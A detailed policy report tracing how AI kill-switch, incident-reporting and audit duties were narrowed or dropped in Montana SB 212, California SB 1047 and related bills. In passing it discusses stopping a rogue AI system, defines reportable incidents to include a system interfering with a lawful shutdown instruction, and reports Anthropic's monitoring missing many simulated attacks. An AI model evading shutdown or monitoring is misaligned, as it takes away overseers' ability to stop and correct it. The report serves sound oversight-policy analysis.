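# How AI shutdown, incident-reporting and audit requirements are weakened or removed as bills become law

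## What shutdown, reporting and audit clauses require, and how a bill changes

Since 2024, lawmakers in several US states and in Congress have written bills aimed at frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which statutes usually identify by the computing power used to train them. These bills tend to require a company to be able to shut its system down, to tell a public authority when something dangerous happens, and to let an outsider check that it complies. The text of such a bill can change a great deal between introduction and signature while its name and the public's description of it stay the same.

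Montana's Senate Bill 212, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), is the clearest example of a bill that lost its shutdown requirement before becoming law. When its sponsor introduced it, the bill required shutdowns of critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The section now in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a risk management policy, a written plan for handling a system's risks that need not include any way to switch it off. Nine months after the governor signed the bill in April 2025, Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still described it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure".

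Most people learn about a bill through its labels. The short title is the name by which an act may be cited, such as the "Right to Compute Act". The enacting title is the formal title inside the bill and usually begins "An act". The bill caption is a one-line description in the legislature's tracking system, separate from the bill's text. Amending the text does not automatically correct any of these labels. How much weight a court gives them is a separate question.

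### What people mean by a kill switch

Emergency shutdown systems are ordinary, standardized equipment in refineries and chemical plants. For AI, a shutdown could mean many different actions, according to *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Someone could disconnect one chip or a whole data center, or block one network address or many. At any of these levels, someone other than the company that built the model may have technical control. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall (2026), in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, that stopping a system locally is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that stopping it worldwide is close to impossible.

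In legislation, the phrase covers at least four different provisions, and a bill can contain any one of them without the others.

A shutdown capability duty requires a company to be technically able to stop an AI system or remove it from control of something. California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), included this duty, but the governor vetoed the bill. Before starting to train a covered model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", meaning it could stop the training and stop running every copy and derivative it controlled. A developer without this capability would have been in breach even if nothing had gone wrong.

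In a separate paragraph, SB 1047 required the developer's safety protocol to describe the conditions for a full shutdown. This arguably matters as much as the shutdown hardware. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School told Hall that companies without the right policies "have no prayer in a kill switch system". But written conditions bind a company only if another clause requires it to follow its own protocol. SB 1047 had such a clause, and readers of similar bills should check for one.

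A duty to test is rarer. SB 212, as introduced in the Montana Legislature, would have required operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to review and test a fallback plan every year, so that the facility could keep running without the AI. Anthropic's tests of its own monitoring suggest why testing deserves its own clause. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that the company ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Those results concern detection, which comes before any shutdown, but they revealed a gap that Anthropic would not have found by only installing the monitor.

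The last type of clause, a shutdown order power, belongs to the government. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a pending bill, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act, including by shutting the system down, after determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in effect in the meantime. The bill also contains a capability duty in a separate subsection, so Congress could delete either provision and keep the bill's name.

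The order power and the capability duty each depend on the other. Without the power, the decision rests with the company that bears the cost of stopping, and Vermeer doubts that a company would use a switch even if it were easy to build. Without the capability, an official may issue an order that nobody can carry out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), argues that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a rogue system's electricity quickly, and that on-site backup power might keep the system running even if they did. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier with Lisa Klaassen, 2026) finds that the question of who decides is itself unsettled, as are what a switch would turn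 off and when using it is justified.

These provisions differ by only a few words. Suppose a bill begins with this invented clause: "A developer shall maintain the ability to shut down its model within one hour."

| After an amendment | What the clause now does |
|---|---|
| "A developer shall describe when it would shut down its model." | Requires a document. A developer with no working switch complies. |
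| "A developer shall test each year its ability to shut down its model." | Requires a test. Failing it is no breach unless another clause makes it one. |
| "The Attorney General may order a developer to shut down its model within one hour." | Gives an official a power. The developer need do nothing until an order arrives. |
| "A developer shall consider maintaining the ability to shut down its model." | Requires a thought. The minutes of one meeting would probably satisfy it. |

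A journalist could fairly call every one of these a shutdown provision.

### Reporting and audit clauses

An incident-reporting clause depends on its trigger, its deadline, the authority that receives the report and the penalty for failing to report. SB 1047's trigger was an event that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, such as mass casualties. The theft of a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) could qualify, even if nobody had been hurt. The developer had to tell the state attorney general within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had happened. But fines of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, applied only where a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or amounted to an imminent threat to public safety. If a report was merely late, the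 attorney general would have had to rely on remedies such as an injunction.

The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, would give companies 15 days to report an incident to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Reportable incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended system conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in economic damage. Events during structured testing do not count. The deadline is five times as long as California's, but the federal clause might well give companies more reason to report, because its fine of up to $2 million a day does not depend on whether any harm resulted.

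The main features of an audit clause are who audits, against what standard, how often, and who sees the result. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from January 2026 and give it access to their unredacted records. The auditor would have checked the developer's compliance with the bill's safety section, following best practice and state regulations. The public would have seen a redacted report, and the attorney general could have requested the full one. The AI Kill Switch Act includes audits only as one way the Secretary would confirm that a company had obeyed a shutdown order, so there would be no audit unless the Secretary had issued an order.

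Audit and reporting clauses depend on wording elsewhere in the bill, so an amendment can weaken them without changing their text. If a committee removes the duty to have a shutdown capability, an auditor who checks compliance with the statute will no longer check for one. Similarly, a narrower definition of "critical harm" means companies must report fewer kinds of incident.

### From introduction to signature

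State procedures differ in detail, but the 23 steps in the Montana Legislature's *How a Bill Becomes a Law* follow the usual pattern. A member introduces the bill and the presiding officer refers it to a committee. The committee holds a public hearing, may vote to amend the text, and reports "do pass", "do pass as amended" or "do not pass". On second reading the whole chamber debates the bill and can amend it again. On third reading members vote yes or no, with no further amendments, and the journal records each member's vote. Because that vote is on the whole bill as it then stands, it is weak evidence of what a member thought of a clause the committee had already removed.

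The bill then goes through the same stages in the second chamber. If the second chamber changes the bill, the first can accept the changes or ask for a conference committee with members from both chambers. A regular conference committee may consider only the disputed amendments, while a "free" one may revise any part of the bill, including parts the chambers already agreed on. Once both chambers have approved identical wording, staff prepare the enrolled bill, the final text that goes to the governor, who signs it, vetoes it or lets it become law unsigned. SB 212 went from introduction to signature in less than twelve weeks.

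Montana used to print bills on paper whose color showed their stage: white for the bill as introduced, yellow after the first committee, blue for third reading, and tan and salmon in the second chamber. Online, the colors now appear mostly as words. For example, a committee amendment to Montana's SB 212 is headed "1st Reading-white" next to the name of the member who requested it, which is a useful first clue to where a change came from.

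### Struck words that look like law

An amended bill marks the words it adds and deletes. According to *Types of Markup Used in Bills*, a table from the National Conference of State Legislatures, about half the states draw a line through deleted words and underline new ones. Arizona prints new language in capitals, and New York puts the words it is removing in brackets. When someone copies the text, brackets remain because they are characters, but a line through a word is formatting and usually disappears, so the deleted word stays in the sentence unmarked.

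In plain text, the amended print of SB 212 from the Montana Legislature loses its strike marks, so its title reads "REQUIRING SHUTDOWN CAPABILITIES A RISK MANAGEMENT POLICY", with the deleted words "SHUTDOWN CAPABILITIES" still in place. The broken grammar makes that error noticeable, but further down, the old sentence requiring operators to be able to disable the AI's control reads normally, and nothing in the plain text shows that the committee had struck it. The enrolled bill has the corrected title on its first page, but in plain text its back page still has the jumbled one. A copy of the California Legislature's *SB 1047* (2024) similarly runs two legal tests together, "positive safety determination. limited duty exemption", where one had replaced the other. California's official text files put symbols around deleted and added words, according to the California Legislature's *Bill Documents*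 help page, but a third party's copy may drop them.

A correctly marked print can also mislead readers by leaving out earlier deletions. The Pennsylvania General Assembly marks only the latest round of amendments and drops previously struck words from the next print. A clause removed in the first committee therefore no longer appears in the print by the final vote, and the only way to find it is to compare the versions.

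Some descriptions of enacted laws include requirements that were removed from the bill. Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, wrote on its blog that Montana's law requires "a kill switch that lets humans take over, and annual safety reviews". Both requirements were in the bill as introduced, but neither is in the law. It is unclear whether the writer relied on a plain-text copy, an old description or something else.

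Some leftovers are in the official text. The Montana Legislature's *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Bill Drafting*, a guide for its drafting staff, warns that provisions an amendment has removed "can be inadvertently left in the title". Cross-references can also become outdated. SB 1047, as it passed, set a penalty for auditors who violated paragraph (6) of the audit subdivision, but that paragraph requires the developer to publish the audit report. The ban on misrepresentations by auditors is in paragraph (7). Somebody probably renumbered the paragraphs without updating the reference.

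### Ways to weaken a clause

Leaving accidents aside, lawmakers have a fairly small set of methods for making a duty lighter:

- Substitution: a lesser duty takes the place of the original, as when "ensure the capability" becomes "develop a policy".
- Narrower definition: the duty keeps its wording but covers fewer companies, models or events.
- Longer deadline: the company gets more time to report or to act.
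- Postponement: the duty starts later, through a delayed effective date or a start date inside the clause.
- Conversion to a voluntary scheme: "shall" becomes "may", or an agency publishes standards that companies are free to ignore.
- Rewriting after passage: the governor obtains changes to a bill that both chambers have already approved.
- Omission from a successor bill: after a veto or a defeat, the sponsor returns with a new bill that lacks the clause.

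Some changes make a bill stricter. A California Assembly committee analysis of SB 1047 proposed outside audits from 2028, but the bill passed with a start date of 2026. Delays can also have reasons other than concessions to industry, since companies and agencies may need time to prepare. However, the Montana Legislature's *Bill Drafting Manual* (2024) tells drafters to delay an effective date only in extraordinary circumstances. Montana also has an open process for changing a bill after it passes. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Amendatory Veto* (2026), the governor may return the bill with recommended amendments for both chambers to consider. In New York, the governor and legislature agree on changes before the governor signs a bill, then make them through a later law called a chapter amendment.

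Omission is the hardest of these changes to see, because a new bill has no struck text to show what was dropped from an earlier one. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, followed SB 1047 and requires large developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework. It leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement, but readers can see this only by comparing the two bills.

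## Montana: a shutdown duty replaced by a written policy

In Montana, the change happened within one bill, SB 212, and can be traced by comparing its versions. The bill was mainly about limiting government restrictions on computing, not about shutdown. Its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, had passed the country's first "right-to-mine" law, for Bitcoin miners, in 2023, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025). SB 212 extended the idea to computing in general. It lets the state, its counties and its cities restrict the private, lawful use of computers only where a restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Section 4, on AI in critical infrastructure, was the only part that put a duty on companies.

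### Section 4 before and after the amendment

Section 4 applies to a "deployer", meaning any individual, company or other organization that uses an AI system. The list of facilities comes from an older trespass law, Montana Code Annotated section 82-1-601, *Definitions* (2025). It has 22 categories, including refineries, power stations, dams, water treatment plants and prisons. The amendment kept both definitions and rewrote nearly everything else in the section. The table compares the bill that the Montana Legislature received on January 24, 2025 with what is now section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated.

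| | Introduced bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Any AI system that controls a facility "in whole or in part" | Only a "critical" AI system that does so |
| Main duty | "ensure the capability to disable" the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time" | "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system" |
| Content of the policy | A fallback mechanism, plus a redundancy and mitigation plan, so that the facility can run without the AI | Must be "reasonable" and consider a recognized framework for AI risk |
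| Upkeep | Implement the policy, review it every year and test it | None |
| Side effects of a shutdown | Consider disruptions to infrastructure | None |
| Alternative way to comply | None | "A plan prepared under federal requirements" |

The amendment looks milder than it was because both versions contain the words "risk management policy". The introduced bill specified what the policy had to achieve and required the deployer to implement it, while the enacted law requires the deployer only to "develop" one. A company that wrote a sensible policy but never implemented it would arguably have complied.

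The deployer writes the policy after the AI is already in control, and section 4 sets no deadline, so a facility could run on AI for months without a policy. Writing a first version beforehand and revising it later would still let the policy reflect how the system behaves in practice, which may have been the drafter's aim.

Section 4 cites, among other standards, "ISO/IEC 4200", which looks like a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. The error does little harm in Montana because the deployer may use any other recognized framework, but it helps show which states copied the text.

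Neither version of the bill names an agency to enforce section 4 or sets a penalty for breaching it, so the shutdown duty might have been hard to enforce even if it had survived, except perhaps in a lawsuit after an accident. The duty's instruction to consider disruptions "when enacting a full shutdown" closely resembles a sentence in California's earlier SB 1047.

### A water plant under each version

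Suppose a private company runs a town's water treatment plant and lets an AI system set the chlorine dose and turn the pumps on and off. The system misreads a sensor and starts adding far too much chlorine.

Under the introduced bill, the company must already have a way to take the AI off the controls and put a person back on them within a reasonable time. A court would have to decide how long that is, though for drinking water it would presumably be short. The company must also have considered what happens next, since simply stopping the dosing equipment would send untreated water into the pipes. Because the bill requires a yearly test, the company should have checked within the past twelve months that it could run the plant without the AI. If it had removed the manual controls to save money, it would have been in breach from the day the AI took over, even if no one was harmed.

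Under the enacted law, the company can first ask whether its system is covered. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) for the act, in section 2-10-203, defines "critical artificial intelligence" as a system that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one. MultiState notes that the act does not define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the same phrase for decisions about matters such as people's jobs, loans and housing, which would not include setting a chlorine dose. But a court would probably read the phrase more broadly in a section about refineries and dams, because under the Colorado meaning the section would apply to almost nothing.

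The company could then argue that one of the definition's exclusions applies. The definition leaves out systems intended for "a narrow procedural task", for preparatory work, for improving something a person has already done, or for detecting deviations from an earlier pattern of decisions. Keeping chlorine at a level an engineer has chosen might qualify as a narrow procedural task. The definition also sensibly excludes a long list of ordinary software, such as spreadsheets, firewalls and spam filters. Another exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, answer questions or generate content, if an acceptable use policy forbids unlawful content. The company might try this exclusion if the plant's controller were a general-purpose language model acting as an agent. That argument seems weak if the model is opening valves, but the text does not clearly rule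 it out.

If the system does count as critical, the company needs a reasonable policy. The policy could provide for an alarm and a telephone call to the vendor, with no manual controls and no drill. A small part of the shutdown duty arguably survives, because the policy must consider the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or a comparable standard. NIST's framework recommends mechanisms to disengage or deactivate a system that performs badly, so a policy that ignored the subject might not be "reasonable". But a company can consider the recommendation and reject it, and the law also lets it choose a comparable framework instead.

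The company might not need a new document. Since 2018, federal law has required water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to prepare emergency response plans. Section 4 accepts a plan prepared under federal requirements and does not explicitly require the plan to cover AI. A court could well infer that requirement, but if it did not, the company could comply with a plan written before it bought the AI system.

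### What the deleted interest could mean for a later shutdown rule

The amendment also changed the act's definition of a "compelling government interest", the kind of purpose that can justify a restriction on computing. The definition includes a list of examples. In the introduced bill, the first example was ensuring that someone could shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The committee replaced it with ensuring that such a facility "develops a risk management policy". The committee kept the other examples, which concern fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers.

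Suppose a Montana county responds to the chlorine incident with an ordinance requiring manual controls at every AI-run water plant, and the company sues. The county would first argue that it has not restricted computing, since the company can keep its AI as long as someone can stop it. That defense may fail because the act's definition of "government actions" includes any "condition" that restricts the common or intended use of computing resources. The company would still have to show that the condition restricts its use of those resources and infringes the property and expression rights that Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) protects, but an owner who wants a fully automated plant has a plausible case.

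Next, the county would have to identify a compelling interest. This would have been easy under the introduced bill, which listed the county's purpose first among its examples. Under the enacted law, the county has to argue that its purpose qualifies. It can rely on the words "includes but is not limited to", which leave the list open, and on the obvious importance of safe drinking water. The company would reply that lawmakers considered this interest and removed it, so they must have thought a policy was enough. The county seems to have the better argument, since removing an example from an open list does not make the purpose illegitimate. How much a court would infer from the deletion is harder to say, and depends on the court's approach to interpretation.

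The last step may be the hardest for the county. The act's definition covers only interests that "cannot be achieved through less restrictive means". The company can argue from section 4 that the legislature has already chosen a less restrictive means, the written policy. The county would then need to show that written policies are inadequate. It could probably do so after a poisoning, but it would have much less evidence before any accident, so the amendment is most likely to matter for a rule meant to prevent the first accident.

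The standard resembles strict scrutiny in constitutional law, which, according to MultiState, puts the burden of proof on the government and "is very difficult to satisfy". Jake Morabito of the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which writes model bills for state lawmakers, described the list similarly in testimony supporting New Hampshire's version. He argued that the listed interests leave government enough flexibility while "placing a high bar for any regulations that go beyond". On that view, a shutdown rule went from being easy to justify to being hard to justify.

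The legislature is in a stronger position than a county because it can amend the Right to Compute Act or pass a shutdown law that expressly applies despite it. However, the act's findings trace the right to compute to the Montana constitution's guarantees of property and free expression. If a court agreed, a later statute could not simply set the right aside. But courts decide for themselves what a constitution protects, and the legislature's findings do not bind them.

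Some of the other edits gave the government more room to impose restrictions. The introduced bill recognized only compelling interests "in public health or safety". The Montana Legislature's enrolled bill drops that limit, so a city could now rely on other ways of protecting the public. The edits also removed "fee" from the list of government actions, although a law that imposes a fee might still count as a law. The Senate committee probably made these cuts too. The bill's history shows no later amendment, and Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, a report on the Senate floor debate three days after the committee vote, quotes the restriction clause without the health-and-safety limit. The deleted words still appear in a plain-text copy of the Montana Legislature's committee version, but so does everything else the committee struck.

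### Who asked for the change, and who voted for it

Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested the committee amendment that removed his own shutdown clause, according to the amendment's heading in the Montana Legislature's files. The amendment gives no reason for the change, and the heading would not show whether someone else had suggested it.

The rest of the written record does not explain the change either. LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), a page on a commercial bill-tracking service, lists a Senate committee hearing on January 30 and the committee's vote on the amended bill on February 25. A witness, a utility, a colleague or Zolnikov himself might have raised a problem in the nearly four weeks between them, but the page gives only dates and outcomes. The Daily Montanan interviewed Zolnikov around the time of the floor debate and correctly described the new policy requirement, but did not mention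 that it had replaced a shutdown duty.

The bill emerged from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana on whose board Zolnikov serves, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. Neither that report nor any version of the bill connects the institute to the amendment. Zolnikov's own comments fit more than one explanation for the amendment. He told the Daily Montanan, "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way". That aim could explain dropping a mandate on companies, but the duty to keep human control of dams and power stations was also fairly narrow and detailed, and he had introduced it himself a month earlier.

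Pluribus News also reports that both chambers unanimously passed a separate bill against "kill switches" in the same session. That bill bars the remote disabling of cars and electronic devices without a court order or warrant, with some exceptions. It addresses someone else switching off a person's property, whereas the clause in SB 212 would have required operators to be able to take their own systems off the controls.

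The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* (2025) has since praised the written policy as governance that "adapts as best practices evolve, instead of freezing technology in statute". This is a fair argument against detailed technical mandates, but it has less force against the clause the committee removed, which prescribed no technology and required only human control within a reasonable time.

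No recorded vote tested support for the shutdown duty on its own:

| Date in 2025 | Vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 25 | Senate committee, bill as amended | 13 | 0 |
| February 28 | Senate, second reading | 50 | 0 |
| March 1 | Senate, third reading | 50 | 0 |
| March 21 | House committee | 20 | 0 |
| March 27 | House, second reading | 61 | 39 |
| March 28 | House, third reading | 61 | 38 |

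*Senate Bill 212*, Olness and Dietrich's (2025) page in Montana Free Press' tracker, shows that all 58 House Republicans and three Democrats voted for the bill on the floor, while every other Democrat who voted opposed it. All eight Democrats on the House committee had supported the same text six days earlier. The Senate had already removed the shutdown clause when the House received the bill, and nothing in these records suggests that the missing clause caused the shift among Democrats.

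### Which titles are out of date

The bill caption is the only label on SB 212 that is out of date. The short title, "Right to Compute Act", never mentioned shutdown. The committee changed the enacting title, the one Montana's constitution regulates, from "requiring shutdown capabilities" to "requiring a risk management policy". It also removed "shutdown" from the heading of section 4, and the codified heading matches that change.

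The bill's caption still reads "Creating the Right to Compute Act and requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". LegiScan uses it as both the bill's title and its summary, on the same page as a link to the enrolled text, which contradicts it. Olness and Dietrich use the same wording and list the legislature's official bill-tracking system among their sources. Because two separate trackers have identical wording, it almost certainly came from that system, and nobody updated it when the text changed.

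The caption, "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure," was not quite right even in January. It could be read as requiring facilities such as power stations to shut down. The introduced bill required deployers to be able to disable the AI's control and to keep the facility running when they did, but it did not require them to shut anything down.

A different mistake spread through the press. On April 21, five days after the governor signed the bill, the campaign RightToCompute.ai issued a press release, which Journal of Cyber Policy published as *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025). According to the release, the new law mandates a shutdown mechanism and an annual risk management review with fallback procedures. This description is much more detailed than the caption and closely follows section 4 as Zolnikov introduced it. The release also quotes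 the limit to interests "in public health or safety", which is missing from the enrolled bill. The release was probably based on the introduced text, or on a copy that had lost its strike marks.

The error made the law look more protective than it is, and the campaign presented the two safeguards as a balance between innovation and safety. There is no sign that the campaign knew about the error. *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, a local report from westernmt.news at about the same time, lists the same two safeguards and shares several quotations with the release. In August, *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* (Boeh, 2025), an article for a South Carolina think tank, recommended Montana's law as a model and still listed "override mechanisms that put humans back in control" among its key provisions.

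Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)*, an entry in a database of technology policy, is also out of date. It describes the introduced bill accurately, but its timeline ends on January 24, 2025, with the bill "under deliberation".

MultiState reported the change correctly the week after the signing, quoting the deleted duty and explaining that only the policy requirement remained. Pluribus News and the James Madison Institute also describe the enacted section correctly.

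### Right-to-compute bills in other states

Montana's act, as amended, became the template for later texts. ALEC's *State AI Policy Toolkit* describes the group's model Right to Compute Act as "inspired by Montana SB 212". The model act and the bills in South Carolina, Ohio and New Hampshire all lack a shutdown duty, and two of the four also lack a requirement for a written policy.

| Text | Shutdown capability duty | Duty to have a risk policy | Infrastructure interest on the list |
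|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212, introduced | Yes | Yes, with yearly review and testing | Ability to shut down and return to human control |
| Montana SB 212, enacted | No | Yes, after deployment | Having a risk policy |
| South Carolina H. 4657 | No | Yes, after deployment | Having a risk policy |
| Ohio H.B. 392, committee version | No | Yes, before or reasonably soon after deployment | Continued and reliable operation |
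| ALEC model act | No | No | Having a risk policy |
| New Hampshire HB 1124 | No | No | Having a risk policy |

South Carolina's H. 4657, filed in December 2025, reproduces Montana's section 4 almost word for word, including the phrase "after deploying the system" and the apparent misprint "ISO/IEC 4200". It contains neither the override mechanisms nor the annual reviews that Boeh had described four months earlier. The bill went to the House Committee on Labor, Commerce and Industry in January 2026.

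ALEC's model act goes further than Montana's amendment by omitting section 4 entirely, so no company has to write a policy. It still keeps "develops a risk management policy" on the list of compelling interests. A state that adopts the model would therefore have a recognized reason to require such policies, but the act would not require them. New Hampshire General Court's *An Act relative to the right to compute* (2026), HB 1124, has the same structure. It passed the House on a voice vote in March 2026 but ended in interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

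Ohio's bill has the same misprint but changes more of the substance. As introduced, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* would have required an operator to "implement" a risk policy that "conforms" to NIST's framework, to an international or other recognized standard, and to all applicable federal regulations. Those verbs are stronger than Montana's "develop" and "considers". A House committee then relaxed the duty to require conformity with federal regulations and only one of the other two.

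Ohio's version would also leave more room for a later shutdown rule. Its list of compelling interests includes the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure, which a duty to keep manual controls would plainly serve. Its limits apply only to local governments and state agencies, and its definition of an agency expressly excludes the General Assembly, so Ohio's legislature could pass a shutdown law without meeting the act's test. Montana's act, by contrast, expressly restricts the state itself and any "law".

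## California's SB 1047: a shutdown duty narrowed, vetoed and left out of the next law

Unlike Montana's clause, the shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 survived the amendment process. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions between then and the enrolled bill of September 3. The duty has nearly the same wording in the first and last versions, but the definition of "full shutdown" changed, as did other parts of the bill that determined how much the duty mattered. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill, and the law that Wiener passed a year later has no shutdown duty.

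### Whose copies a developer had to be able to stop

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession or control "of a person", without specifying which person. Since the definition also mentioned devices "remotely provided by agreement", Wiener probably meant the developer's own machines and any it rented. But the bill defined "person" as almost any individual or organization, so the definition, read literally, could cover a copy on a stranger's laptop.

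| Version | Decisive words | Copies covered |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced, February 7 | "within custody, control, or possession of a person" | Unclear |
| June 5 | "a nonderivative model developer or a person that operates a computing cluster" | Copies held by the developer or a cluster operator, except models released under certain standard licenses |
| June 20 | "A covered model"; "All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" | Derivatives the developer controls; unclear for the model itself |
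| Enrolled, September 3 | "A covered model controlled by a developer"; "All covered model derivatives controlled by a developer" | Only what the developer controls |

The June 20 definition came from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed it in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for its June 18 hearing. Wiener accepted the committee's amendments at the hearing, according to a transcript from the news organization CalMatters. The definition covered stopping "any of the following": training, a covered model, or its derivatives. A developer could therefore have argued that being able to stop training was enough. The enrolled bill changed "any" to "all", which closed that gap.

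The enrolled bill did not define "controlled", and it dropped the earlier reference to rented devices. Rented machines would presumably still count, because the developer decides what runs on them. It is less clear whether a developer "controls" copies of its model that a cloud company licenses and runs for its own customers. That would probably depend on the contract between the two companies, and a developer might avoid the shutdown duty by giving up the right to stop those copies.

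### Cloud providers and critical infrastructure

SB 1047 placed a second shutdown duty on companies operating large computing clusters. The introduced bill required them to have procedures for a full shutdown "in the event of an emergency" whenever a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The version the Legislature passed removed the reference to emergencies and applied the duty to "any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control".

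This duty could have applied to some copies that the developer's duty did not. If someone downloaded an open model and ran it on a very large rented cluster, the cluster's operator would have needed a way to stop it. No one would have had that duty for a copy running on the user's own hardware or on a cluster too small to train a covered model.

The enrolled bill also required a developer carrying out a full shutdown to consider, "as appropriate", whether it could disrupt critical infrastructure. This sentence is missing from the California Legislature's April 16 version and from the committee's June summary of the duty, so Wiener probably added it during the summer. Montana's introduced bill later included similar language. The sentence addresses a real danger, since stopping every copy of a model at once could hurt people if hospitals or power companies depend on it. It would not have excused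 a developer for failing to build a way to shut a model down, but it could have given a developer a reason to delay a shutdown or to stop some copies before others.

### Which models and developers the duty covered

The introduced bill applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to models with similar abilities trained with fewer. On June 5, Wiener removed the similar-abilities test and added a requirement that the computing also cost more than $100 million at market prices. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi called this the change that severely weakened the bill. As computing became cheaper, a developer could train an increasingly capable model for less than $100 million without owing any duties under the bill, including the duty to be able to shut the model down.

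Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) explains the argument for the cost test, which was that cheaper computing would otherwise bring smaller companies under the bill. Even before the change, the duty was aimed at future models, since the Assembly committee estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced existing models had used roughly a tenth of the computing threshold.

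Another June amendment broadened the duty. Under the introduced bill, a developer needed a shutdown capability only until it could reasonably rule out that its model had a hazardous capability, such as enabling someone to make a biological weapon. A developer that did so before training would never have needed a shutdown capability. The committee removed this exemption, so every covered model needed a shutdown capability, however safe its developer believed it to be. The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not judge a model's abilities before training it, and the committee agreed that the timing was confusing. The committee also thought it made little sense to exempt some of the largest models entirely.

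### Reasonable care

The bill's general safety standard changed twice. Under the early versions, the test was whether a developer could "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability. The June 5 version required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. In August, Wiener replaced this with "reasonable care", the standard courts use in ordinary negligence cases. Brookings judged that the August change probably meant less rigorous safety work and more legal certainty.

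The change had little direct effect on the shutdown duty, which never contained the word "reasonable". A developer who tried hard to build a shutdown capability and failed would still have been in breach. The change mattered more for the safety protocol, including the shutdown conditions it had to describe. The protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty of reasonable care, so a court would probably have compared the developer's shutdown conditions with what other careful developers did.

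### Enforcement before anyone was hurt

The rule that fines required harm or an imminent threat was a late addition. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Calvin, who was senior policy counsel at one of the bill's sponsors, lists it among the August changes.

Suppose a developer spends $250 million on a covered model, excluding salaries but including $200 million for computing, and never builds a way to shut the model down. Under the introduced bill, a court could have fined it up to $25 million for a first violation, even if no harm had occurred. Under the enrolled bill, a court could have fined it only if the violation led to harm or an imminent threat, and the maximum would have been $20 million. But the state could have fined cluster operators up to $50,000 for a first violation of their own shutdown duty without showing any harm.

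The enrolled bill allowed the attorney general to seek an injunction for any violation and attached the harm condition only to the fines. A judge could therefore have ordered the developer to build the missing switch, although Calvin notes that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with AI risk, also said in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that courts could act before a critical harm. Brookings overstated the change when it wrote that the attorney general could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already happened. KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* made a similar error, reporting that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe.

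The introduced bill limited injunctions to cases of harm or imminent danger, and the enrolled bill dropped that limit. The amendments may therefore have made early injunctions easier to obtain, even though they made early fines impossible in most cases.

The introduced bill also listed "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" among the remedies a court could grant. The August amendments deleted that remedy from the list. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, since the enrolled bill allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", but the attorney general would have had to argue for one under a statute that didn't explicitly mention it.

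### The Frontier Model Division and perjury

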